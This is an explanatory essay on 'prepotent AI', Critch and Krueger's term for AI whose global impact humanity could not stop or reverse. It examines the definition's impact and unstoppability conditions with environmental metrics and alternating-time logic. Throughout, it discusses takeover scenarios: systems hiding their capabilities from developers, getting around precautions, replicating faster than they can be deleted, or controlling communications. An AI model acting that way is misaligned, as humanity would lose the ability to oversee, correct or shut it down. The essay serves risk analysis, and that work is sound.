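# Prepotent AI: Systems Whose Global Impact Humanity Could Not Stop or Reverse

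## What is prepotent AI, and where does the idea come from?

Prepotent AI is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and whose impact no group of living humans could stop or reverse. The term comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 paper by Andrew Critch, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal. The concept is part of the study of existential risk, which covers events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

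An AI system is prepotent if its impact on the world would be global and humanity could not stop or reverse it. Many of the other terms researchers use for dangerous AI describe how clever a system is. A brilliant machine that its owners can switch off is not prepotent, but a fairly stupid one might be if it spread quickly enough.

### The definition

Critch and Krueger apply the word to any AI system or technology whose deployment would transform "the state of humanity's habitat" and would meet two conditions in doing so:

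- The impact condition is that the change be "at least as impactful as humanity". Its effects must match everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
- The unstoppability condition is that the change be "unstoppable to humanity". No "concurrently existing collective of humans" could stop or reverse it, even if all the members suddenly agreed that they should. Altering the character of the change does not count as stopping it.

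The clause about agreement excludes the usual reason people fail to stop something, which is that some of them do not want to.

Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" as "any collection of one or more automated decision-making units". The units may work together or against each other, and so may the people who built them. The definition covers a chatbot on one server, and also all the trading programs on the world's stock exchanges taken together. Critch and Krueger include tools, agents and "societies of machines", and add "none of the above" to cover systems that no existing label fits.

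"Habitat" means wherever humanity lives, "currently the Earth", so the definition would still apply if humans moved or spread elsewhere. A system is prepotent only in relation to humanity. Critch and Krueger later suggest that one human population could become "relatively prepotent" over another, and that a treaty might forbid AI that brings this about.

The definition concerns what a system would do if someone deployed it, so a system can be prepotent while it sits unused on an isolated computer. One of the failures that worry the authors is a development team releasing such a system without recognising that it is prepotent. A system could also become prepotent after it goes into use. The authors' term "prepotent AI deployment event" covers both cases, because humanity's loss of control from that point on may be much the same.

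In an example of the second case, a group of developers, Group A, runs a powerful AI system that manages an online machine-learning service. The system is not prepotent because it lacks one key cognitive ability. Around the same time, another group, Group B, releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent, although neither group released a prepotent product.

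Several related terms are often used alongside prepotent AI. Transformative AI, a term from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not anyone can stop it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) is prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive, so "misaligned" here refers only to AI that would be lethal to the species.

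On these definitions every MPAI is prepotent, and every prepotent AI is transformative. Critch and Krueger conclude that the corresponding deployment events, if they happen at all, must happen in a fixed order. Writing T for the time of each event:

T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(MPAI)

A system could pass all three marks on the day of its release, or pass them years apart. After the first, people may still be able to reverse the transformation. After the second, they can't reverse it but might still be able to direct it, which many would call control. After the third, they can no longer prevent human extinction.

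### Turing and Wiener

The worry long predates the term "prepotent AI", and Critch and Krueger cite two early statements of it. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (1951), the computer scientist Alan Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he thought that at some stage people would have "to expect the machines to take control".

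In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises output. The owner goes bankrupt on an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener warned more generally about any machine that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started it, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to step in before it is over. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

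Wiener seems to be the closer precursor. In Turing's story, the machines win because they think better than people do. Wiener's bottle factory does its damage by following a crude rule faster than its owner can read the accounts, and his word "irrevocable" is close to the unstoppability condition. But the factory ruined only one business, and the owner could have shut it down at any time in those six months with the right information. The 2020 definition adds a threshold for the size of the change and the question of whether all of humanity, acting together and knowing what was going on, would still fail to stop it.

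Most of the literature in between followed Turing. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) covers that history. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's work on superintelligence in the 2000s and 2010s gave the argument its standard form, in which sudden progress produces a generally capable, goal-directed superintelligence that can dominate the world. Almost any goal would then lead it to catastrophe because of what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources and freedom from interference.

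By 2020 critics had challenged most of those premises. As Burden recounts, some doubted that progress would be sudden. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI would look like a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, and others questioned whether it would pursue goals in the sense the argument required. Burden does not think these objections defeat the case for worry, but they left it dependent on a picture of future AI that a reasonable computer scientist might not accept.

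### Why a new word

Critch and Krueger wanted a concept that would survive such a refusal. They grant that a superintelligence is probably possible to build and would plausibly be enough to threaten human survival, but they think the definition demands too much. A system does not need to beat the best human minds in practically every field to be dangerous, and Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to them to assume something like a rational agent. They prefer to start from narrower abilities that might each be enough, which they call "minimum viable existential risks": doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, replicating too fast for civilisation to intervene, or talking nations into ceding their resources.

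Critch and Krueger are equally cautious about agency. An earlier research agenda, written by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein in 2014, started from the question of how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it. Critch and Krueger try to base few arguments on the "beliefs" or "desires" of AI systems, and classify the systems by their impact on society. They also hope the concept will stay useful "even as AI paradigms might shift". This is credible because the definition contains nothing about neural networks, rewards or training, so it can be applied unchanged to systems built with a quite different technique.

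The definition gives an engineer very little to measure. A laboratory can test a model's reasoning in an afternoon, but whether humanity could stop the model depends as much on people, power stations and governments as on the model itself. "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" acknowledges part of this difficulty. It proposes research on which capacities are enough to make a system prepotent, but asks how anyone could find out without building many such systems to experiment with. It can offer only a mixture of theory and small-scale contests between learning systems.

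"Prepotent" is an existing English word meaning very powerful, or superior in force or influence. Critch and Krueger chose the noun "prepotence" over the more usual "prepotency" to match "intelligence" and "omnipotence". They warn that its cognates in several Romance languages, such as *prepotente*, mean arrogant, overbearing or despotic. They do not reject these connotations but find them more specific than they intend, which is reasonable because the category has to include mindless replicators.

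Critch and Krueger use "existential" to mean human extinction, while Bostrom uses the word more broadly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes a definition of this broader kind, which adds to extinction "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" refers to intelligent life that began on Earth. This would include futures of deep suffering and permanent lock-in to a bad social order. Critch and Krueger leave these out because extinction is more concrete and people agree more readily that it is bad. Critch has used the phrase "societal-scale risks" for the other outcomes, according to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post that quotes an interview with Critch.

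Even the meaning of extinction is unclear in some cases. ARCHES acknowledges that if digital copies of human minds outlived the last biological human, it is not obvious whether humanity would be extinct. These ambiguities don't affect the definition of prepotence, because neither of its two conditions mentions death. An AI could meet both even if everyone lived comfortably under it.

### The term since 2020

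People began using the term more loosely almost immediately, including some close to those who defined it. CHAI's May 2020 announcement of the report described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence, likely to come before it, and sufficient for a "substantial (arguably inevitable)" existential threat. "Arguably inevitable" goes well beyond the report, which explicitly does not argue that catastrophe is likely.

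On a web page about the report, Critch roughly defines prepotent AI as globally transformative and "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated human effort. The report, to which Critch refers readers for the precise wording, is stricter in two ways. It excludes systems that people could stop with great difficulty, and it considers whether people could reverse a system's effects, which is harder than turning the system off, as Wiener's factory owner discovered. Critch also calls the property "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence". This must mean that it requires less cognitive ability, since a human-level system with a working off switch would not be prepotent.

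The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, interviewed Critch for its AI Alignment Podcast on 16 September 2020, with separate segments on prepotent AI and its misaligned form. The blog post *The Need for Better Terminology* is enthusiastic about the term. It adopts the definition unchanged, suggests that prepotence may be more useful than superintelligence for thinking about extinction, and raises the good question of whether a superintelligence that was not prepotent is even a meaningful idea. Rohin Shah summarised the same interview in the Alignment Newsletter, a widely read digest of research, without using the new term. He reported that Critch dislikes the plan of building an AI to protect humanity if that AI would be "uncontrollable", in the sense that humanity could not stop it, because a mistake would be fatal. This description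 includes the part of prepotence about being unstoppable but omits the size of the change the AI would cause.

Shah's choice of words was typical. "Prepotent" appears to have stayed rare, while the main alternatives have become much more common. Burden's history describes the field moving from vague talk of superintelligence to transformative AI, which has the impact condition but not the unstoppability condition. "Loss of control", which has also spread, emphasizes unstoppability over impact. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit concentrated on the risks of misuse and loss of control. By February 2026 the phrase was also a test category. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) scores language models on "Loss of Control & Power Seeking" as one of seven dimensions of catastrophic and existential risk, with higher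 scores for models that more readily give unsafe responses. These scores describe how a model behaves under test and cannot show whether humanity could recover from anything the model did.

The two authors have also used other terms. In 2023, *TASRA*, by Critch and Russell, sorted "societal-scale" risks from AI by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. Krueger's (2026) commentary in *Fortune* is titled *Rogue AI is already here*. An unfamiliar adjective was perhaps always unlikely to catch on over phrases that seem clear to everyone.

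Critch and Krueger had themselves glossed prepotence as "an irreversible loss of control for humanity", so the newer phrase is related to their term. Writers who keep the word "irreversible" come closest to the original idea. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats "permanent human disempowerment" as an outcome distinct from both extinction and the collapse of civilisation, which is roughly what prepotent AI would bring about if it were not lethal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment (getting an AI to act on the values of the people it serves) would make it permanently impossible to reassert control. This is very nearly the unstoppability condition, but it assumes superintelligence, and the word "prepotence" was invented to avoid that assumption.

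## How large a change is "at least as impactful as humanity"?

The impact condition compares an AI system's effects with "humanity's transformation of the Earth thus far", but Critch and Krueger give no unit or number for that transformation. Because it includes everything people have done, the condition requires a larger change than the definition of transformative AI chosen by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which requires only a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

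The definition needs a minimum size because irreversible effects are very common. If an automated logging operation wiped out the last population of a rare beetle, no collective of humans could bring the beetle back, even if everyone alive agreed to try. Without the impact condition, that logging system would be prepotent, as would almost any machine that had ever done something permanent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, give a harmless example of permanence in the QWERTY keyboard. Its inventors patented it in 1878, many people now think the layout is a poor one, and it is still very unlikely to change. (It would fail the unstoppability condition too, since people who all agreed to switch keyboards could do so.)

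### Putting numbers on the baseline

One measure of humanity's impact is the mass of all the solid objects that people have made and still use, most of it concrete and gravel. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham et al., 2020) estimates that in 1900 these objects weighed about 3% as much as all living things. Their mass has recently doubled about every 20 years, and in 2020, give or take six years, it equaled the dry mass of living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Buildings and infrastructure now outweigh all trees and shrubs. Since farming began, people have also roughly halved the mass of the world's plants, from about two trillion tonnes to about one trillion.

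The crossover date depends on what one counts. It is earlier, 2013, if one includes demolished buildings and other solid waste, and later, 2037, if one includes the water in living things but excludes waste.

According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, puts the remaining wild mammals at 60 million tonnes, about 5% of total mammal biomass.

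Humanity's impact is even larger when measured from an earlier starting point. Our World in Data reports that the biomass of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85% over the last 100,000 years. But pre-human biomass can only be estimated, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes media and campaigners for largely ignoring how uncertain those estimates are.

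People have changed anywhere from about a tenth to four-fifths of the world's land, depending on which changes are counted. *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues, 2021) found that people had transformed more than 80% of land to some degree by 2017. About 51% was in landscapes where crops, pastures and cities cover at least a fifth of the ground. *Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems* (Theobald, Oakleaf and colleagues, 2025) counted only industrial pressures such as mining, roads and modern farming, and left out traditional practices such as hunting and shifting cultivation. It classed 10% of land as highly modified, 20% as moderately modified and 43% as barely modified. *Functional saturation of Earth's habitable domains* cites estimates that people had strongly modified 14.6% of land by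 2015 and put measurable pressure on about 75%.

Global temperature is probably the best-monitored measure of humanity's impact. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C by 2025, relative to the 1850–1900 average, and was adding 0.27 °C per decade.

These measures would set very different thresholds for an AI system. A fully automated construction industry that built at the recent human rate of 30 billion tonnes a year would take about 37 years to match the existing 1.1 trillion tonnes of human-made things. An automated economy that warmed the planet at the present rate would need about 50 years to match the warming so far. Matching humanity's effect on land may be impossible if only untouched ground counts, because less than a fifth of land is still untouched. An AI system would have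 to transform fields and cities that people had already transformed, and somebody would have to decide how much that should count.

The timing of humanity's impact also depends on the measure. Ellis and colleagues estimate that people already inhabited 72.5% of the land in 10,000 BCE, so by that measure hunter-gatherers had most of the impact. If we count concrete instead, half of the impact has occurred since about 2000. Critch and Krueger name the agricultural and industrial revolutions as though their importance were obvious, but it varies with the measure.

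"Thus far" is also ambiguous. It could mean up to 2020, when Critch and Krueger published the definition, or up to the day the system is deployed. Elhacham and colleagues expect human-made mass, including waste, to exceed three trillion tonnes by 2040 if present trends continue. On the second reading, a system with just enough impact to be prepotent today could have the same effects in 2040 and not qualify, only because people had built more in the meantime. That would be a poor reason to stop worrying about it, so a fixed baseline seems better.

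Any sensible measure also has to count changes that undo humanity's effects on the Earth, as well as changes that add to them. An AI system that dismantled every city and replanted the forests would remove almost all of those effects, and this would be as large a change as the one humanity made.

### Three hard cases

Most scenarios people associate with prepotent AI, such as machines that consume the planet's resources, would meet the condition on any of these measures. The condition is harder to apply to changes that are large in one respect and small in others. In the three cases below, nobody can stop or reverse what the AI system does, so only the size of the change is in doubt.

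If an AI system installed a permanent worldwide dictatorship that ran the farms, factories and power stations much as before, the forests, the climate and the stock of concrete would develop as they would have anyway. The change would be close to zero on every physical measure.

The wording of the definition partly supports the view that this regime fails the test, because the AI must transform "the state of humanity's habitat", and a habitat is ordinarily a physical place. But the two revolutions that Critch and Krueger include in the baseline changed much more than the landscape. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe the agricultural revolution as a move from hunting and gathering to large, settled civilisations, which is a change in how people live and who rules them. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) lists power and inequality, and the values that steer humanity's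 future, among the areas where AI could have lasting effects.

Critch and Krueger's treatment of extinction gives a stronger reason for counting the dictatorship. They treat any AI that makes the Earth unsurvivable for humans as automatically prepotent. They also stress how narrow the conditions for human life are, so a fairly small physical change, for example in the composition of the air, might be enough to kill everyone. Such a change would leave the buildings standing and might alter the land less than farming has. If it always meets the impact condition anyway, then significance must include significance for people as well as physical size. A permanent loss of self-government for everyone on Earth is then a very strong candidate for meeting the condition.

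The size of a change also depends on what it is compared with. A regime that froze the world as it is today would change very little compared with the present, but nearly everything compared with the centuries of invention and political change that might otherwise have followed. The word "transform" suggests a comparison with the present, but most people who fear a permanent dictatorship are thinking of the lost alternatives.

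If an AI system designed and released a pathogen that killed half of humanity, about four billion people, the pandemic would be by far the worst disaster in recorded history. But it may not be as large a change as everything humanity has ever done. The world had about four billion people in the mid-1970s, and it already had cities, industry and nuclear weapons. The survivors would inherit the infrastructure and could eventually rebuild the population.

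Disease can reshape a landscape. Ellis and colleagues point out that the collapse of populations in Latin America and the Caribbean around 1500, after colonisation and imported disease, is visible in the history of land use. That effect was regional, though, and the definition requires a change equal to everything humanity has done. On physical measures, the pandemic almost certainly falls short. If significance means harm to people, it may qualify, since it's hard to name anything in the baseline that did as much harm so quickly.

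This pandemic probably does not by itself make the AI prepotent. The impact condition is a threshold for the size of a transformation, and a catastrophe can be appalling without reaching it. Critch and Krueger set aside weapons that AI might help people develop, and invite readers to judge how far their arguments apply to catastrophes short of extinction. A government that used "prepotent" as its only category of unacceptable AI would therefore overlook some of the worst things AI could do.

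The impact condition exists to exclude cases like a computer worm that copies itself to every computer on Earth and survives every attempt to delete it, but slows each machine down only very slightly. Such a worm fails the condition on any reasonable measure, whether physical, economic or political.

But the definition has no time limit, and small effects add up. If the worm wasted enough electricity to warm the planet by a thousandth of a degree each year, it would match human-induced warming to date after 1,370 years. Humanity's own impact took more than 12,000 years to accumulate, so it would be odd to rule out slow changes on principle. Yet calling the worm prepotent today would also be strange when its warming would take more than a thousand years to reach that level. Anyone applying the condition therefore has to choose a time horizon, and a century or two seems reasonable for most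 purposes. The worm could also become prepotent much sooner if it acquired new abilities.

### Can significance be measured without value judgements?

Scientists who try to put human impact on a single scale have to decide how much each kind of impact matters. Theobald and colleagues are unusually open about how they do it. They divide the land into small squares. For each human activity, they multiply the share of the square it covers by an intensity between 0 and 1:

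modification = share of the square covered × intensity

Housing has an intensity of 0.85, a field with one crop a year, such as wheat, has 0.39, and pasture has 0.30. A square half covered by housing therefore scores 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, slightly more than a square entirely covered by wheat. Where several activities overlap, the formula combines their scores so that the total never exceeds 1.

The intensities come mainly from estimates of how much non-renewable energy each land use consumes. This choice is defensible, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But a conservationist who cared mostly about rare grassland species might well rank the wheat field above the suburb, and no further measurement would show that this ranking was wrong. Ellis and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting human landscapes into categories instead of placing them on a single scale from low to high impact.

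Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone face the same difficulty with social change. They distinguish its breadth (how many parts of life it affects) from its extremity (how large the change is for its time). Nuclear weapons had an extreme effect on a few areas of life, while electricity changed almost all of them. To show how exceptional the industrial revolution was, they plot average economic output and war-making capacity over about 4,000 years, and both curves turn sharply upwards. These are real quantities, but choosing them involves a judgement about what mattered, and a historian with a different view might plot infant mortality or the number of living languages.

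Some cases can be settled without deciding how to weight the measures. For each measure, one can divide the change the AI would cause by the change humanity has caused. Under any weighting, the system meets the condition if every ratio is at least 1 and fails if every ratio is below 1. The machines that consume the planet would pass, and the worm would fail over any time horizon that most people would choose. Weights would be needed only when some ratios are at least 1 and others are below it.

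This helps, but choosing the measures still requires a value judgement. The dictatorship fails if the list contains only mass, land, mammals and temperature, but becomes a mixed case if somebody adds political freedom. So the answer to the question is no, at least for the cases people are likely to argue about. That doesn't make the impact condition meaningless, since the same is true of many useful concepts, including "catastrophe" and "war crime". But two people could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is prepotent.

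The height of the threshold is also a choice, and Critch and Krueger do not explain why they set it at the impact of all of human history. An AI system that permanently ruined half of the world's farmland would alarm most people, but its impact would fall well short of humanity's transformation of the land, and perhaps of every other item on the list. A tenth of humanity's impact would surely be enough to worry about if nobody could reverse it.

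### Judging the size of a change in advance

Applying the impact condition before deployment requires a forecast. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define three levels of transformative AI by an AI technology's potential for impact, because they think nobody can be certain beforehand how much change it will cause. They expect claims about which developments would lead to which level to be "highly subjective and uncertain", and suggest pooling expert opinions.

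History gives little reason for confidence that an assessor could recognize a technology with this much impact in advance. Even with two centuries of hindsight, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology caused change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Steam power is the obvious candidate, but clusters of inventions and social conditions seem to have caused the change together. Someone who carefully inspected a steam engine in 1770 would have learned how it pumped water out of mines, but little about the wider changes it would contribute to.

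The same problem of attribution affects AI. Critch and Krueger ask whether System A has "brought about" the result if it builds System B, and System B then makes the Earth unsurvivable. They leave the definition of "bring about" open, and note that any scientific claim that a system will not have such an effect must settle it first. The question matters just as much for the impact condition. If everything A's descendants do counts as A's impact, a modest research assistant might qualify as prepotent, but if none of it counts, a system could avoid the label by delegating all of its work.

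Critch and Krueger also list several ways developers could underestimate a system. Developers might never try to assess it, or might lose track of how it interacts with the world after its release. The system might also behave in ways that hide what it can do, either because people have unintentionally selected for such behaviour or because it has learned to get around their precautions. Critch and Krueger conclude that avoiding these mistakes would take "a rigorous scientific theory" for recognising prepotence.

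Without such a theory, it is much easier to rule a system out than to rule it in. A thermostat or a program that only plays chess has no plausible route to global change. An assessor can estimate the capabilities of a system with wide access to networks, money and laboratories, but will struggle to estimate how large a change it would eventually cause. Waiting until the change could be measured would give a better but still uncertain estimate. Even for global warming, one of the most closely studied changes in history, Forster and colleagues give a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C for the human contribution over the last decade. If the system also meets the unstoppability condition, the better estimate would come too late to help anyone stop the change.

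## What does it mean that no human effort could stop a system?

The unstoppability condition concerns what people could do once a system is in use. Whether a given system counts as unstoppable can depend on small differences in how one reads two of Critch and Krueger's phrases, "concurrently existing collective" and "ability to reverse or stop" an impact.

### The wording

A collective can be any group, from the staff of one company to everyone alive. "Concurrently existing" means its members live at the same time, so it cannot include people not yet born. Suppose undoing a change would take 200 years of steady work. The people alive at the beginning could start the job but could not make their great-grandchildren finish it. Taken literally, the definition would class that change as unstoppable, even though successive generations might well reverse it. Critch and Krueger probably did not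 have such a case in mind, and it seems reasonable to let the first generation rely on later ones.

"Ability" means what a group could do if it chose to, so people are able to do many things that they will never do. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, illustrates the difference between being unable and being unwilling with a locked door, which keeps a person out even if they want to enter.

The stipulation that everyone suddenly agrees also covers the people who defend the system. Suppose an AI system runs a worldwide dictatorship and a million loyal soldiers guard its data centres. The rest of humanity might have no chance against them. But if everyone suddenly agreed to stop the system, the soldiers would agree too, and they could walk in and cut the power, so the system would not be prepotent. To be prepotent, it would have to be able to manage without its human guards and technicians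 after they had turned against it.

A system is prepotent only if people can't stop its impact, which may continue even after they stop the machine. If an AI system released an organism that spread by itself across the world's oceans, the organism would keep spreading even if the system's owners switched it off the next morning. But if a program that handled much of the world's trade ran on satellites that nobody could reach, people could still end its impact by ignoring its messages and trading in some other way, even though the program would go on running.

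Altering a change does not count as stopping it, so a system can be prepotent even if humanity can "channel or direct" its impact, as Critch and Krueger put it. If machines were covering the continents with solar panels, persuading them to spare the national parks would be well worth doing, but it would not stop the change. If altering a change counted as stopping it, hardly anything would be unstoppable, because people can nearly always make some small difference to a process they cannot end.

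But a large enough alteration looks much like stopping. If people could not shut the machines down but could confine them to one desert, the remaining change would be far smaller than humanity's own effect on the Earth. The definition does not settle this case. The natural rule is to count an alteration as stopping the transformation only if it keeps the change below the threshold in the impact condition.

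### Stopping and reversing

A system is unstoppable in Critch and Krueger's sense only if people can neither stop nor reverse the transformation it causes. Stopping it means preventing further change, and reversing it means restoring what has already changed.

No human effort could stop a system if people could not end the process it drives before the effects become large enough to meet the impact condition. Suppose that AI-run factories are melting an ice sheet. If people can close the factories when a tenth of the ice has gone, the process is stoppable, and the system is not prepotent if that loss is too small to meet the impact condition. The loss may still be irreversible, because the ice will not return for thousands of years. If people can close the factories only after all the ice has melted, closing them achieves very little, and the system could be prepotent. So could a system that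 does all its damage in one afternoon and then shuts itself down, because people would have no chance to stop it in time.

An unstoppable process can also have reversible effects. If indestructible pumps kept draining a lake but people kept refilling it fast enough, the lake would still be there and the pumps would not have transformed anything.

It is more useful to call an impact reversible if people could restore the particular things used to measure it, such as forest area or air temperature, to roughly their earlier levels. If "reverse" meant restoring everything exactly, the word would add nothing to the definition, because no change as large as humanity's own could be reversed. Such a change would kill people or wipe out species, and nobody could bring them back.

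### A reconstruction in the logic of group ability

Critch and Krueger define prepotent AI only in words. Computer scientists have a formal language for describing what groups can and cannot bring about, and translating the condition into it reveals some choices that are easy to miss in the English. The translation below is a reconstruction that Critch and Krueger might not fully accept.

The language is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). It describes the world as a game. At each moment the world is in some state, every player chooses a move, and the moves together determine the next state. A strategy specifies a player's move after every possible history of the game. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the players in group A have strategies that make ψ true whatever the other players do. One example in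 the paper is a railway crossing with two players, a train and a gate controller. The controller can keep the train out of the gate but cannot force it in, while the two together can get it through.

Let H be everyone alive, and let the other players be the AI system and the natural world. Let s mean that the transformation is over, either because it has halted or because its effects have gone. The sign ◇ means "at some point", □ means "from then on", and ¬ means "not". The condition then becomes:

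¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩◇⟨⟨H⟩⟩□s

In words, humanity has no strategy guaranteed to reach a state from which it could keep the transformation stopped permanently. The formula includes □ because a temporary pause does not count as stopping it. If people could halt the machines every Sunday but the machines always started again on Monday, most of us would not say that people could stop them.

The definition covers every collective of humans, but the formula refers only to humanity as a whole. This is enough because a larger group can do anything that a smaller group inside it can do. Suppose the engineers at one company have a strategy that ends the transformation whatever anyone else does. If all of humanity acts together, the engineers can follow that strategy while everybody else does as they please, and it will still work. So if humanity cannot stop the system, neither can the engineers or any other group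 of people. Wang proves the same result in Marc Pauly's coalition logic, which is simpler and covers a single round of moves.

Humanity may be able to stop a system even if no single company or country can. For example, if two governments each hold one of the two keys needed to turn a system off, neither can stop it alone, but together they can. A long list of companies and countries that could not stop a system by themselves is therefore only weak evidence that humanity could not stop it.

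The logic also clarifies the phrase "reverse or stop". Wang shows that a group may be able to guarantee that one of two things will happen without being able to choose which. For example, people might have a plan that forces the system either to halt or to undo its work, but lets the system choose which. They could guarantee neither a halt nor a reversal, yet the transformation would certainly end. It would be silly to call this system unstoppable, so s covers both outcomes.

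"Whatever all the other players do" is a very demanding standard, though. Suppose a program can run in either of two data centres, and people can raid only one at a time. Each time people choose a target, the program chooses its location at the same time. People have no strategy that is sure to catch the program, because it might guess right every time, but it has no strategy that is sure to escape either. Alur and colleagues point out that in games where players move at the same time, one side's inability to force a result does not give the other side the power to prevent it.

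If the program picks its data centre at random, each raid has a 50% chance of success, and ten raids have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. Under the formula, humanity still cannot stop the program, because no number of raids makes success certain. That is surely too strict a standard of ability. It would also imply that surgeons cannot remove an appendix, because no operation is certain to succeed.

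The condition means only that people cannot make sure the transformation ends. It might still end because the machines break down or the system stops it.

### Knowing which action would work

A group can have a strategy that would succeed without knowing what it is. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) describes a traveller who comes to a fork. A sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. The traveller has a strategy for reaching prosperity, which is to take the correct road, and knows that such a strategy exists, but doesn't know how to reach prosperity. Naumov and Tao therefore use separate symbols for having a strategy and for knowing how to achieve a goal. They also describe cases in which someone has a strategy without knowing that there is one.

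Suppose a system would shut down for good if anyone typed in a certain 20-digit number, but nobody knows the number. Humanity is able to stop the system in the sense that somebody could type those digits this afternoon. But trying every possible number at a billion guesses a second would take more than 3,000 years. If "ability" means only that a successful action exists, then a strong password can never make a system unstoppable. For practical purposes, being able to stop a system has to mean that people could find a successful action in time.

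Groups add a further difficulty because their members may know different things. Naumov and Tao assume that a group can use all the information its members have between them, as if they had shared it all. On that assumption, the earlier result about larger groups still holds, so if a small group knows how to stop a system, any larger group that contains it does too. In one of their examples, three people decide by majority vote, so any two can force a result. One pair lacks the information to use its votes well, while another pair has it.

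Critch and Krueger stipulate that everyone wants to stop the system, but that shared wish would not make everyone an expert. People also would not necessarily know that others shared the wish, or what to do about it. Naumov and Tao mention the Two Generals' Problem, in which two commanders can win only by attacking together but can't rely on their messengers. Both want to attack, but neither can be sure that the other will. An AI system that controlled the world's communications could put all of humanity in that position. Unanimous agreement may therefore achieve much less than it seems to, unless the stipulation also includes a plan and a way of spreading it.

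Limited information also makes the condition much harder to check. A computer can test an ATL formula in time proportional to the size of the model when all the players can see the whole state of the game, but Alur and colleagues show that no general procedure can test every formula when players see only part of it. Even somebody with a perfect model of the world and an AI system might have no sure way to tell whether people could stop the system.

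### Two readings of "unstoppable"

On the strict reading, a system is unstoppable only if all living humans, acting in full agreement, would fail to stop it. This is the natural interpretation of the definition, and it ignores the harm that stopping the system would do. If people could stop a system only by wrecking every power station and computer on Earth, most of them might die in the famine that followed, but on this reading the system would not be prepotent.

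That is hard to accept as a guide to danger. Critch's web summary of his report with Krueger uses a looser phrase, "impossible or very difficult" to turn off. This suggests a feasible-effort reading, on which a system is unstoppable if no coordinated effort that people could realistically make, with bearable sacrifices, would succeed. This reading is closer to what most people care about, but it is incomplete until we specify how much sacrifice is bearable, how long people have, how likely success must be, and whether they may use other AI systems. Logicians have extended ATL to handle the first three.

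*Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (2015) considers whether a group has a strategy it can carry out with limited resources, such as fuel and money, rather than whether it has any strategy at all. It notes that there are several ways to define a strategy's resource use. The limit might apply only to the group or also to its opponents, and what the group uses early can reduce what it has later. Both details matter because a growing AI system might use up or destroy the resources that people needed to fight it. No logic can be used to decide which losses are bearable, though. Deaths have to count for more than money, and people will disagree about how many deaths would be too many.

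For the time limit, *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (2025) describes formulas stating that a group can always reach its goal within k units of time. A limit matters most when the system grows. Suppose that a program begins with 1,000 copies of itself, that the number doubles every hour, and that people can delete 100,000 copies an hour. If x is the number of copies now, the number an hour later is:

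2x − 100,000

This is less than x whenever x is below 100,000. After six hours there are 64,000 copies, and people who start deleting then will wipe the program out within two hours. After seven hours there are 128,000, and people deleting at the same rate will never catch up. (In reality growth would slow when the program ran short of computers.) So the program becomes unstoppable after about six hours, even though the program itself hasn't changed. Critch and Krueger's notion of a deployment event covers this case, since it includes the moment when a system already in use becomes prepotent. But if people would need a day to notice the program, they would never have a realistic chance of stopping it, and it makes more sense to call it prepotent from the start.

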